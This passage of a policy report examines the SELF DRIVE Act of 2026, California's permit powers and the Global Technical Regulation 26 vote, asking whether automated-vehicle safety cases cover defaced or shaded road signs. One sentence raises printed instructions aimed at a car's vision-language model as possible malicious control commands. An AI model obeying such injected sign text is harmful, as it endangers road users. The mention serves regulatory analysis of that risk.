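NHTSA can buy an ordinary car and test it on any track, but a driverless taxi might not drive outside its mapped area. The company would have to add the track to its map, and the test procedure would have to specify whether the map may include the sign.

A narrow test therefore seems feasible, using perhaps a dozen published kinds of damage and shade that don't stop most drivers from reading a sign. It would set a minimum standard and identify cars that can't handle ordinary wear, but passing it would show little about how a car handles patterns outside the test.

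### The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026

Congress is considering a bill that relies on a safety case instead of a test. Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, introduced it as H.R. 7390 on 5 February 2026. The *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026) would bar a company from selling an automated driving system (ADS), or a vehicle equipped with one, without a safety case supporting the company's conclusion that the system poses no unreasonable risk.

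The safety case would have to describe the operational design domain (ODD) and the hardware and software, including each sensor's capabilities. It would also have to include the hazard analyses and the manufacturer's own criteria for acceptable performance, and explain how the ADS achieves the listed competencies, such as responding to pedestrians, emergency vehicles and school buses, recognising the limits of its ODD, and complying with state and local traffic law.

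Road signs aren't on the list. The duty to comply with traffic law comes closest to covering them, since a car that misses a stop sign breaks the law whatever caused the error. The bill also requires a cybersecurity plan that covers attacks, intrusions and "false and malicious vehicle control commands". A printed instruction aimed at a vision-language model might count as such a command, but an ordinary sticker on a speed limit sign probably wouldn't.

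No authority would have to review the safety case before the car goes on the road. The manufacturer would keep it and give it to NHTSA on request. NHTSA would have until 30 September 2027 to turn the safety-case requirement into a federal standard, and if it missed the deadline, it would only have to explain why to two congressional committees. Within four years of the bill becoming law, NHTSA would have to recommend any further standards for automated driving systems it considers necessary.

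The bill also lets NHTSA set "objective content requirements" for safety cases, which could matter more for signs than these deadlines. NHTSA could use them to make every manufacturer report how many painted, stickered and shaded signs it tested and how many its cars misread. Such a rule would be much easier to write than a pass-or-fail test because a count is objective even if nobody agrees on an acceptable error rate.

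The bill would replace NHTSA's current crash-reporting order for ADS vehicles with a national database. Companies would report crashes that involve a death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, a towed vehicle, or a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user. FreightWaves' *Self-driving bill greenlights revenue-generating rigs* (2026) notes that an earlier draft also required a report whenever the police filed one, and gave companies 20 days to report a crash instead of the current bill's 30. The deadline for the database rule, 30 September 2026, has already passed, so Congress would have to change it.

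Supporters mainly want one set of rules for the whole country. Latta argues that there is no federal framework for this rapidly advancing technology, and that one would help the United States compete with China. Tesla expects the bill to save lives and increase American manufacturing, and Honda welcomes a single national standard, according to Fox News' *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states*. Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) quotes Representative Gus Bilirakis, who argues that self-driving cars can prevent crashes caused by human error. A car could do that and still misread painted signs, so its safety case should include a measurement of that weakness.

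Brooks (2026), who heads the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, told a House subcommittee in January that companies could deploy cars without notifying the public or undergoing even a minimal federal safety evaluation. He compared the safety case to a quiz that manufacturers "write themselves, grade themselves, and never have to turn in". He also objected that the bill leaves out driver assistance, although it has been involved in far more deaths than higher levels of automation, and that regulators wouldn't receive data on incidents that don't involve a crash.

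Brooks was discussing a draft, but these criticisms also apply to the bill that Latta introduced. They apply to existing law too, since a company can already deploy a driverless car with ordinary controls without federal evaluation, and no federal rule requires it to write a safety case. The bill would be a modest improvement because it would require one. If a manufacturer never considered painted signs, its safety case would have a visible gap, though NHTSA might not ask to see the document until after a crash.

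The SELF DRIVE Act has made little progress since February. The last action listed in FastDemocracy's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026) is a House subcommittee's vote of 12 to 11 to forward the bill on 10 February. In June, Peters, Fischer and Little reported in *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (2026) that the parties on the full committee had not agreed on the bill, but that the committee's leaders still hoped to include it in a larger transport package. Another committee had voted 62 to 2 for separate rules that would require a safety case showing that an automated truck is at least as safe as one with a human driver. The SELF DRIVE Act doesn't require that comparison. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its session ends in early January 2027, someone will have to introduce it again. Sidley Austin's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to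 Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that two earlier versions, from 2017 and 2021, failed to become law.

### What California can require

The federal government regulates how companies build vehicles, while states regulate drivers and the use of vehicles on their roads. *An Overview of the NHTSA Office of Automation Safety Activities* (Balk, 2026) lists licensing, traffic laws, registration and inspections among the states' responsibilities. This division is less clear for a car with no human driver, because the software is both part of the vehicle and its driver.

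California's Department of Motor Vehicles requires separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. A company that wants to charge passengers also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission. To get a deployment permit, the manufacturer has to describe where and when its cars can operate, and certify that they are designed to obey traffic law there. California therefore has to approve deployment in advance, which federal law does not require, but much of that decision still depends on what the manufacturer declares. There is no known requirement to test the car with a painted or shaded sign.

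California can also act quickly when something goes wrong. In October 2023, the DMV suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, about three weeks after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Since July 2026, the state's police have been able to issue a notice to a company when its driverless car breaks a traffic law. These notices could reveal a missed stop sign even if nobody was hurt, provided an officer saw it.

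The SELF DRIVE Act would limit these powers. A state couldn't prohibit a manufacturer with a safety case "in whole or in part" from selling its vehicles or introducing them into interstate commerce. States also couldn't require their own reports of crashes that the national database covers. They would still control traffic laws, registration, inspections, insurance and general consumer protection. Brooks had warned that the draft threatened most of these powers, so these exceptions address part of his criticism.

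It is less clear whether California could still refuse a deployment permit. The state could argue that the permit concerns driving on its roads, while the bill protects only the sale of cars. A company could answer that a robotaxi it can't operate is worthless, so refusing the permit amounts to a partial ban. Adam Raviv, a lawyer at Sidley Austin, expected the draft to cut the patchwork of state rules "to tatters", according to FreightWaves' *2026 AV bill a game changer for heavy trucking* (2026). If he is also right about the introduced bill, the United States would lose its main check before deployment without gaining a federal one. California could still penalise a car, but only after it had run a defaced stop sign.

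### What the vote for the global rules requires

The United States voted for Global Technical Regulation 26 (GTR 26) in June 2026. Under the 1998 Agreement, it must submit the regulation to its rulemaking process and try to reach a decision promptly. If it hasn't decided after a year, it must report on its progress. The first report would cover the period up to June 2027.

The vote doesn't oblige the United States to adopt the rules, and they have no force on American roads until it does. To adopt them, NHTSA would have to publish a proposal, consider comments and write requirements that meet the legal test of objectivity. That would be difficult for the requirements the Alliance considers too vague to test. NHTSA could also adopt only some parts of the rules. The vote doesn't replace self-certification with type approval or require the United States to accept approvals from other countries.

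GTR 26 may still affect American cars indirectly. A company that wants to sell the same driverless car in Europe will need a safety case for the authorities there, and NHTSA can already demand documents from manufacturers during an investigation. If a European authority has asked how the car handles painted signs, NHTSA could ask for the company's answer.
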